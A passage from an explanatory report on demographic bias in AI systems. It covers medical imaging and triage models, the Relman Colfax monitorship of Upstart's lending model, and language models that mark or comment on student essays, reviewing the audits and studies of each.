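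These were convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, and tests of newer methods have had mixed results. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) examined models that learn from images paired with text. FairCLIP, an earlier correction, improved racial fairness by 34% over an uncorrected model when used directly, but by only 14% after transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained model to new data. The paper's own method, which changes the model's internal features, still improved it by 32%.

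*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a correction that reduced gaps by sex, age and race both on data from the training source and on data from another source. The researchers replaced the last layer of an image network with a classifier built from decision trees, and combined this with active learning, in which the training process selects the most useful new examples. This is good evidence that a correction can transfer, but the test used only two collections, the same American ones from California and Boston.

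Larger, more general models have not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading chest X-ray model on five international datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

Many developers don't run such tests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read fetal scans. Only 27 tested the model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven checked fairness by the mother's characteristics, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points. No study set a fairness limit in advance or tested a bias correction on new patients as they arrived.

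### Different patients or a failing model

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the cause may be a different mix of patients, as in the example of severe and mild cases. To check this, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes measuring performance separately on the new hospital's patients who resemble those used to build the model. Prediction errors were larger for patients less similar to the original ones, and the separate results could change the conclusion about whether a model had failed. A hospital could do the same within each racial or gender group to see whether a performance gap comes from patients unlike the original ones.

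Patient mix doesn't always explain the decline. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, most models did worse at another hospital than at the one where they were trained. Adjusting statistically for differences in patients' recorded characteristics helped very little. The hospitals may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or the same characteristics may have meant something different at each one.

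A large difference in base rate worsened the predictions of a model that estimates whether patients will still be taking opioids months after surgery. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested the Stanford model on VA patients. The share of patients with prolonged use was 14.7% at Stanford and 34.3% in the VA. The probability that the model ranked a patient with prolonged use above one without it fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 in the VA (0.5 would be chance).

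At Stanford, the researchers had found no differences in this score between groups. In the VA, it was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others. It was 0.63 for patients with earlier opioid prescriptions and 0.68 for those without. The Stanford test covered 8,301 patients and the VA test 397,150. A gap of 0.02 is easy to detect in the VA test, but the researchers could have missed one that size in the smaller Stanford test, so some of these gaps may have existed at Stanford too.

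Retraining on VA data raised the overall score to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier prescriptions remained. For patients with earlier prescriptions, the model was also useful to doctors over a narrower range of decisions. Naderalvojoud and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two groups. This would be less controversial than separating models by race, because earlier opioid use is directly relevant to the prediction.

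### When the purpose changes

All of these studies treat a new hospital as a source of different data. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that the social setting matters too. They describe a "Portability Trap", in which designers apply a solution made for one social setting to another, where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and the same method can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work. But a fair system has to reflect its setting, and the more closely it does so, the harder it is to reuse elsewhere.

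Which error matters most depends on how a model's prediction is used. Selbst and colleagues compare a résumé screen with a court. An employer that wrongly lets a weak candidate through loses a little time on an interview, while a court that wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous may keep that person locked up. People also respond to a model's advice in different ways. If judges follow a risk score only some of the time, a fairness guarantee based on its thresholds no longer holds. The same would be true if doctors overrode a model more often for some patients than for others.

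The argument also applies within a single field, since two courts may have different concerns about fairness. According to Selbst and colleagues, technical methods for adapting a model to new data help only to a limited degree, because these methods represent the setting as a change in the statistics of features and outcomes. This argument is conceptual, and it is stronger for some uses than others. Hospitals probably agree that an X-ray model should not miss more disease in women than in men, and some corrections did transfer between hospitals. They are much less likely to agree on who should get a scarce place in a care programme.

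US health systems used a well-known algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses, but it predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients, so their costs understated their illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

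Predicted cost could be a good target for an insurer setting next year's budget. It became a source of bias when health systems used it to decide who needed care. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the bias, and neither would retraining it on newer cost data.

### Chat models as medical advisers

Using a general chat model in an emergency department is an extreme case of moving a model to a new use, because its developers trained it to be safe and even-handed in ordinary conversation. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* found that language models handled distribution shift and missing data in emergency triage better than conventional models did. But this result is about overall performance, and the same study found bias by sex and race.

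The usual audit changes the description of the patient, much as name-swapping tests in hiring change the name of the applicant. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) started with 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version without a social description and 23 versions with one, such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused". Nine models answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers. The questions covered how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, where to treat the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

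The largest differences were in mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one if the patient was unhoused than if the case had no description. Descriptions such as "Black" or "unhoused" had much less effect on urgency, raising the score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the models. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

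A larger version of the study, with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real. All nine models showed the same pattern. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* states that mental health assessments were recommended six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. This is far more than the differences in the earlier version, and such a multiple depends heavily on the baseline. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the published study compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with the models' own answers to cases without a description.

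Newer models' recommendations also change with how the patient is described, though the size of the effect varies widely. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt described a 42-year-old with the same toothache, and only the patient's race and sex varied. All three models changed some recommendations. For example, GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients by 0.05 steps on a five-step scale, which is equivalent to moving about one patient in twenty up by one step.

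The three models' diagnoses also matched only slightly more often than random guesses would. A patient's treatment would therefore depend much more on which model the dentist used than on the patient's race. Some models' answers also changed when the form included "Race/Ethnicity: Not stated" instead of leaving the line out, so even the baseline was not neutral.

Forced choices between patients can produce larger effects. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* tested a general model on 30,618 decisions about which patients should get priority. When patients' social descriptions changed, the model gave them substantially different priority despite equivalent medical needs. The researchers recommend withholding details that should never affect priority, such as whether the patient is a hospital donor. They caution that they tested only one model, in October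 2025, on artificial choices, and that a system in clinical use might behave differently.

An audit can also find no bias in a model that does badly for everyone. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* explains that three doctors agreed on the right level of urgency for 60 cases. The researchers then ran each case under 16 conditions that varied race, gender and other circumstances. They detected no effect of race or gender, but the tool underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies. TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) adds that the results were too imprecise to rule out differences between groups that would matter to patients.

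### Which differences are medically justified

These audits show that a model's output changes with how a patient is described, but whether it should change is a medical question. Saravi and colleagues did not check which recommendations were correct, so they call their result "demographic-cue sensitivity" rather than clinical bias.

A description of a patient can justify different advice if it changes how likely a disease is, how well a treatment works or how safely the patient can recover. A patient with nowhere to live may need a hospital bed after an injury that someone else could recover from at home, so some of the extra admissions for unhoused patients could be reasonable. Income does not justify scanning one patient's head and not another's when their symptoms are the same.

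The size of the difference also matters. If depression is more common in a group, a doctor may have reason to ask its members about their mood more often, but that would hardly justify a psychiatric assessment for most people who come in with a sprained ankle. More care is not always better, because invasive procedures carry risks.

Yang and colleagues propose that a model should rely on a trait only as much as the trait actually affects the disease. Their clear example is sex, which affects the risk of breast cancer. Race is harder because it may affect health indirectly, for example through income, and the strength of that link varies between places and over time. An adjustment that is justified in one city may therefore not be justified in another. To handle this, auditors can have doctors decide before the test whether a patient's description should change the advice in each case, and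 by how much.

As in hiring, prompt instructions do not fully remove bias in medical models. Bhansali (2025) tested prompts meant to reduce socioeconomic bias in clinical recommendations and found that some disparities remained and varied by model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also found differences among three Chinese models. One, Qwen, recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women. A hospital that switches models would need to repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same prompt.

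### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before anyone relies on it. The hospital runs the model on recent cases, or on current patients without showing doctors the results. Once the outcomes are known, it compares error rates and calibration across patient groups. If it finds a problem, it can change the threshold, recalibrate the model or decide not to use it. US hospitals have reason to do this themselves, since the Food and Drug Administration did not require testing at outside sites when Yang and colleagues wrote their paper.

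A model needs to be tested again if its use expands. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who was truly at risk. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the original kind of patients it was still only 22, so the model had not decayed.

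Small hospitals often have too few patients to test a model precisely. Suppose a model finds 70% of the women who will get pneumonia after surgery, and a hospital wants to estimate this share to within 5 points. The margin of error for a share p among n patients is about 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n], so the hospital needs about 320 women who had pneumonia. If it performs 3,000 operations a year, half of them on women, and 2.3% lead to pneumonia, it will see about 35 such women a year and need more than nine years to reach 320. After one year, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the hospital could miss a serious gap.

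Even a national health system can have too few cases to measure a difference between groups precisely. The VA performed 13,118 operations on women in 2013, and about 300 of them would have led to pneumonia at the overall rate of 2.3%. Davis and colleagues could use only a fifth of that year's operations for testing. They estimated that the pneumonia model caught a smaller share of cases among women than among men, but the difference could have been anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

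Validation also requires analysts, whom small hospitals may not have. Licences for commercial models can also forbid local recalibration or retraining, which may prevent a hospital from fixing a problem it finds. Davis, Walsh and Matheny want vendors to relax these limits and publish their plans for maintaining models. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues for building models where hospitals will use them. Its example is X-ray software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, in former miners in southern Africa. Building a model locally avoids some of the mismatch but requires more data and staff than testing one.

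Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals could instead pool their data through the networks they already use to exchange health records. Ten hospitals of the size in the example could collect 320 cases in less than a year. Pooling works best if the hospitals have similar patients and use the model in the same way. Otherwise a large gap at one hospital could disappear in the combined figures, as the gaps for individual jobs did in pymetrics's totals.

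## Upstart's lending model, tested for fairness while it kept changing

Davis and colleagues could follow their surgical models for ten years because they kept unchanged copies, but a company may replace a commercial model before an outside auditor finishes testing it. This happened to Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored the lending platform Upstart under a December 2020 agreement. The firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white ones and identified an alternative that would have narrowed the gap, but by then Upstart was using a newer model. When the monitoring ended in March 2024, the two sides still had not agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

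### A model that considered the applicant's college

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014. Banks make the loans and use Upstart's model to decide whom to approve and what interest rates to charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, counted 1.3 million such loans, worth $11.8 billion, in 2021.

The model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, which costs the lender interest. A pricing engine turns these predictions into an interest rate. The applicant gets an offer if the rate is no higher than a participating bank allows, and is rejected otherwise. The same difference in predicted risk can therefore appear as an approval gap at a bank with a low maximum rate and as a price gap at a bank with a high one.

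Upstart said its model used more than 1,500 variables. Most came from ordinary credit files, but some described the applicant's education, including the highest degree, the year of graduation and the average income of the college's graduates. Upstart wanted to reach people with short credit histories, whom traditional scoring often shuts out. In Upstart's own tests, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial and gender group tested. The CFPB published these results in 2019 but did not replicate them.

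Relman Colfax pointed out in its initial report of April 2021 that wider access does not rule out disparate impact. Suppose a new model raises approvals from 50% to 65% in one group and from 40% to 48% in another. Both groups gain, but the impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.74.

The dispute began in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report on quotes it had requested from Upstart for a $30,000 loan. The group had varied the applicant's college and kept details such as income and savings the same. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which the model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed. It attributed about half of the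 price differences to those changes. The group answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its report covered.

Upstart had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by the admission test scores of their students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. After pressure from the advocates and from Democratic senators, Upstart grouped colleges by graduates' income instead. It also began comparing minority-serving colleges with one another, so that if a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for minority-serving colleges, it would count as 10% above average overall.

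Upstart applied this adjustment only where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. Under federal law, a college is Hispanic-serving if at least 25% of its students are Hispanic, so many such colleges did not qualify. The monitor tested the model only after these changes and did not measure whether they had narrowed any gap.

### What the monitor could see and publish

The Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, signed the agreement with Upstart on December 1, 2020. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required the monitor to report every four months for two years. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart also promised to adopt any less discriminatory alternative the monitor recommended if it maintained the model's "predictiveness" and met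 other legitimate business needs, though the agreement did not say how to measure this.

In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and then sue, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart follow the recommendation.

The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results, so its public reports list which impact ratios were below a threshold but not their values. A reader cannot tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was just below the threshold or far below it.

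The monitor's technical consultants built a copy of Upstart's model and used it to search for alternatives, planning to check promising results in Upstart's own system. They ran the first proxy tests without knowing all the variable names. Relman Colfax later wrote that such safeguards made the work much slower than a company's internal testing.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record an applicant's race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group. This method can work well for large groups, but the monitor considered the estimates too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants and left both groups out.

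### No close proxies, but a gap in approvals

US lending law treats a close proxy for race much like race itself. The monitor looked for variables that were useful to the model solely or largely because they revealed a protected trait. The second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), describes how the monitor tried to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's variables. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of a group and wrongly includes fewer others. Guessing from the size of each group scored 0.434, while two models that used all of Upstart's variables scored only 0.495 and 0.480.

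The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), repeated the test for sex and age. The variables modestly improved predictions of sex, raising the score from 0.649 to at most 0.748. But the score for predicting whether a borrower was at least 62 rose from 0.062 to 0.557. This is unsurprising because many credit variables measure time, such as how long someone has had an account.

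To test whether these variables helped only because they reflected age, the monitor trained the model separately on younger and older borrowers. Removing the variables still made predictions slightly worse, so they carried some information besides age. Upstart already capped many of them, for example by treating every value above a limit as equal to the limit, and later agreed to tighten some of the caps.

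The monitor concluded only that it had found no evidence of close proxies for race, and the test could have missed some. Many weak signals can together act as a proxy, and the test could not show whether variables combined this way inside Upstart's model. The race labels were also estimates, and errors in them would make any variable seem less predictive of race.

A model can have no close proxies and still produce unequal results. The monitor compared approval rates and required a search for alternatives when the impact ratio fell below 0.90. This is stricter than the 0.8 threshold used in hiring. The monitor reasoned that a lender can retrain an automated model and measure the effect fairly easily, while an employer often cannot predict what a different hiring test would do.

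Among applicants from early 2021, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did better than the groups they were compared with. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022.

The monitor found somewhat higher average interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but each gap was below 0.30 standard deviations, the monitor's threshold for a gap that mattered. The parties' joint announcement, Upstart (2024), summarized this result by saying that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

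These comparisons did not adjust for creditworthiness, so they do not show that the model treated equally reliable borrowers differently. The monitor deliberately left out such adjustments because controlling for a credit score would hide the possibility that another measure predicts default equally well with less harm. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor agreed that such gaps were common in credit models and did not by themselves prove a violation.

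### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

The monitor followed the three steps of a disparate impact case. It first asked whether the model disadvantaged a protected group, then whether the model served a legitimate business need. If the model did both, the monitor looked for another model that would meet the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

Such models can exist because a large set of variables usually contains a lot of repetition. Many of Upstart's variables measured nearly the same things. A developer can often drop some of them with little loss of accuracy, and the resulting models may approve different people.

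The search had four stages:

1. An optimisation program chose many different subsets of Upstart's existing variables, looking for ones that reduced the gap while keeping most of the accuracy.
2. The monitor trained a model on each subset and adjusted its settings, such as those that control how the model learns.
3. It measured each model's prediction error and ran the predictions through Upstart's pricing and approval stages to calculate impact ratios.
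4. It ruled out models that were meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary quality checks or harmed another group.

The last condition allowed small losses for other groups. In one of the monitor's hypothetical cases, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor would accept that model because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90. It would reject a model that lowered the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90, however much the ratio for Black applicants improved.

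Deciding what counts as "meaningfully less accurate" was much harder. Upstart measured error by cross-validation. In this method, a developer splits past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until every part has been used for testing.

Suppose a lender's current model, the baseline, approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.80. An alternative model approves 60% and 53%, which raises the ratio to 0.88. The table shows invented errors for both models on five parts of the data.

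| Invented example | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 480 | 520 | 500 | 470 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative error | 486 | 525 | 507 | 475 | 537 | 506 |
| Difference | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The monitor first measures how much the baseline's own error varies. The five baseline errors have a standard deviation of about 25.5, so the standard error, or uncertainty in their average, is 25.5 ÷ √5, or about 11.4. If the lender repeated the exercise on similar data, the average would fall between about 489 and 511 roughly two times in three. The alternative's average error of 506 is inside that range, so the monitor would treat the alternative as able to serve the lender's needs.

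Upstart's method compares the two models on the same part each time. The alternative is worse on all five parts, by an average of 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.4. Upstart would reject the alternative as less accurate.

Both calculations are correct. The errors vary a lot between parts because some loans are harder to predict, but this variation affects both models alike and cancels out in a direct comparison.

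### Two reviews overtaken by new versions

Upstart's regulator, the CFPB, was the first to face the problem of a changing model. In 2017 it gave Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to act against the company for discrimination by its model. The second letter (CFPB, 2020) was to last three years and required Upstart to notify the agency of significant changes before making them, test the model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy in each group, and research less discriminatory alternatives.

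On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and the agency wanted more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the term of its no-action letter so that it would expire on May 30 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). It argued that volatile credit markets required it to make changes "promptly" (RegReport, *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws*, 2022). The CFPB treated the application as a request to end the letter and ended it on June 8 (Orrick, *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter*, 2022).

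Upstart lost its protection from CFPB action over the model, but it could now change the model without waiting for a review. Its reason for wanting this was plausible, since a model that misjudges risk after the economy changes can also harm borrowers. But the requirement that let the regulator review new versions early lasted only until Upstart wanted to make a major change quickly.

The monitor's search produced results that September, ten months after the second report had described it as well underway. The search focused on two alternatives, both tested on applicants from early 2021. The standard error of the baseline's average was 10 points, so the monitor would accept an increase in error of up to 10 points.

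| Compared with Upstart's baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It would have rejected Model 4, which exceeded the limit and would also have approved more people likely to default. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor saw no point in recommending a replacement for the old one. Instead, it recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current model and every later version.

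This was a sensible response, because a search that Upstart runs before each release can keep up with changes to the model. It also shifted the work from the monitor to the company. The monitor asked to see the results and wanted to be able to repeat and verify the process, but only while the monitoring lasted.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart had adopted most of the method by the fourth report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). It was testing for disparate impact before every model update, using the 0.90 threshold and nearly all of the monitor's conditions for choosing an alternative model. It rejected the condition that allowed a small loss of accuracy.

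Upstart argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would reduce its models' accuracy unacceptably. It also said it could not accept the loss of accuracy that some banks tolerate. Its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, and the banks and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to errors in predicting default and early repayment. If the loans earned less than promised, they could take their capital elsewhere.

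The monitor replied that Upstart already accepted uncertainty whenever it released a model. If the company accepted a baseline whose average error might turn out 10 points higher, it could hardly claim that an alternative expected to perform within that range would not meet its business needs. The monitor also warned that developers build the baseline to score well on their chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score worse. It said a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and even an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing".

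The monitor had some evidence that small differences in error between models shrink when the models are used on later loans. It trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables the alternative should drop, so some information about the later loans leaked into the alternative and could have made it look better. The test also used a simpler model than Upstart's.

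Model 2 was also about as good as the baseline at predicting who would default, which addresses the concern that a fairer model would lend to people who could not repay. Default predictions alone don't show whether investors would do as well with Model 2, because they also lose money when borrowers repay early.

The profit estimates are Upstart's best evidence. A 3.6% fall in expected profit could matter to an investor, and the monitor accepted that a court might count it against Model 2. But the estimate assumes that the baseline model's predictions are correct for every borrower. In a separate check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, the baseline and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. The estimate also leaves out any profit from lending to rejected applicants, because nobody knows how many of them would have repaid.

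Upstart's direct comparison is the better way to tell which of two models is more accurate. It cannot show whether the difference matters, because with enough data it would detect even a trivial one. The monitor's range has a related flaw, since it shrinks as the developer runs more tests. It was 10 points with five tests and would have been about 5 with fifteen, halving the permitted loss although nothing about Upstart's business had changed.

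A limit based on the lender's own conduct would avoid both problems. Some lenders keep using a model until its accuracy has dropped by, say, 5%, and accept a fairer alternative if it is less accurate by no more than that. A lender that tolerates such a decline in an ageing model would find it hard to argue that the same decline is unacceptable in a fairer one. Upstart's records, however, give some reason to reject a loss of 4.8 points, since the company normally replaced a model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, to justify the cost of the update.

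The law did not settle the matter either. Under the official commentary on the CFPB's lending rules, the test is whether the business need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, while some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective". The monitor knew of no case that had applied either phrase to a situation like Upstart's. It conceded that a court might demand equal accuracy, but said a court might also require a lender to accept a larger loss of accuracy than the monitor had proposed.

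Upstart offered other ways to reduce the gap, including a form of adversarial debiasing it had developed, which trains the lending model to reduce disparities that a second model detects. Citing the cost of running this method, Upstart planned to use it for approval gaps only when the impact ratio was below 0.80, and to use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the newer method in both cases, but did not verify Upstart's claims about it because the monitoring was ending.

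Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, a scheme that lending law permits for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower rates based on the applicant's neighbourhood, if the participating banks agreed. The monitor and the two organisations declined to collaborate on it but took no view on its merits.

### Lending rules and chat models after the monitoring

In the final report, Upstart, the two organisations and the monitor jointly asked regulators to explain how lenders should test their models and when they must adopt an alternative. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to state in its rules that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. On that reading, the Act would not require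 a lender to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate impact claims.

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2014 a federal bank regulator had barred another student lender, Sallie Mae, from using the same measure. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes.

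Chat models could bring a more direct form of bias into lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave chat models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

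That instruction may stop working in a more detailed prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, similar instructions worked in simple prompts but failed once the researchers added ordinary details about the employer. A lender would have to test the instruction in the exact prompt it uses. The lender usually could not run a search like the monitor's, which requires dropping variables and retraining the model.

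## AI models in schools: marking, feedback and dropout prediction

An essay has no correct mark apart from the ones readers give it, so a teacher who uses a language model to mark essays can check it only against another reader, who may also be biased. A lender, by contrast, eventually learns whether a borrower repaid and can check its model against that record.

General bias tests cover little of what AI models do in schools. On BBQ, the correct answer is "unknown" whenever a story lacks evidence, but a model that marks essays has to judge every essay. Its bias can also take the form of praise for a weak paragraph, which a test for insults or hostile stereotypes would miss.

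### Feedback on identical essays

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models the same 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. In the basic prompt, they told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. In other versions, they added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Asian."

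The researchers compared each word's odds of appearing in the two sets of comments and kept the words whose odds differed by more than chance could plausibly explain. The table lists some of them.

| Student described as | Compared with | More common in comments | Less common in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | No description | spelling, vocabulary, tense, formal | evidence, argument, reasoning |
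| Having a learning disability | No description | great, let's, shorter, simpler | vague, analysis, argument |
| Black | White | great, powerful, perspective, systemic | unclear, evidence, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, appreciate, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data |

GPT-4o told a supposedly Asian student that capitalising "I" would show self-respect. GPT-3.5 advised a supposedly white student to leave out personal opinion and present facts, but encouraged a supposedly Black student to write about young Black leaders.

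The researchers also measured how much of the feedback consisted of each group's 20 most distinctive words. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% without a description to 8.7% with one. For Black students, it rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers had picked these words from the same comments for being different. The figures are therefore better evidence of how large the shift was than of whether it occurred.

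The essays were identical, so the "English learner" had made no more mistakes than anyone else, and the extra comments on language replaced comments on the argument. Some of the shift may still be an appropriate response to the prompt, since a teacher who knows that a student is learning English might reasonably say more about verb tenses. It is harder to see why a student's race should change the feedback. No students received the feedback, so the study did not test whether the differences affected learning.

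When the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha and Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Leaving descriptions out of the prompt should therefore remove much of the problem, provided the school knows what its software sends to the model. Tan and colleagues warn that education companies hold databases that link academic records to race, gender and income. According to Education Week (2026), school products such as MagicSchool commonly run on the tested models, but the study did not include the newest models.

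### When the mark changes too

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an early experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently when the prompt changed the student's race, class or type of school. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* found a different pattern in two later models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, which marked writing by 652 teenagers on a 100-point scale. Adding a description of the writer raised the mark by 2.2 points on average. When the prompt included both a description and a marking rubric, the marks did not differ significantly from those given with neither.

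The results only partly support the researchers' suggestion that newer models may inflate marks for marginalised groups to appear fair. Marks rose significantly for Hispanic and transgender students, but also for white students, and they did not rise significantly for Black or Asian students. Perhaps any personal description makes these models mark more leniently. The sample was also unusual. The teenagers came from a mental health trial, 88% were recorded as female at birth, and they wrote about personal growth and their social and emotional experiences.

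Removing the description still leaves cues in the writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the content of 180 answers fixed and changed the style. Non-native phrasing lowered essay marks by 0.90 to 1.35 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore style, but it made little difference in maths and programming. A school that tested its marking tool only on maths answers could wrongly conclude that it was safe for essays.

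Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, looked for the same problem in 5,592 real essays by American students. In one session they asked GPT-4o to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker, and in another to mark each essay from 1 to 6. They compared its marks with those of trained human markers. Among writers whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native ones. Among the other writers, it was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. Differences by gender were slight.

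The researchers conclude that GPT-4o can infer a student's first language to some extent. It was right about 82% of the time on average, but 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better than that on only one of the six topics.

The larger errors also don't show that GPT-4o marked these students differently because it had identified them as non-native. The essays it correctly identified probably had the most second-language features, which could make them harder to mark regardless of who wrote them. Two thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote on one topic, and only 26 to 60 wrote on each of the other five, so the results for those five are uncertain.

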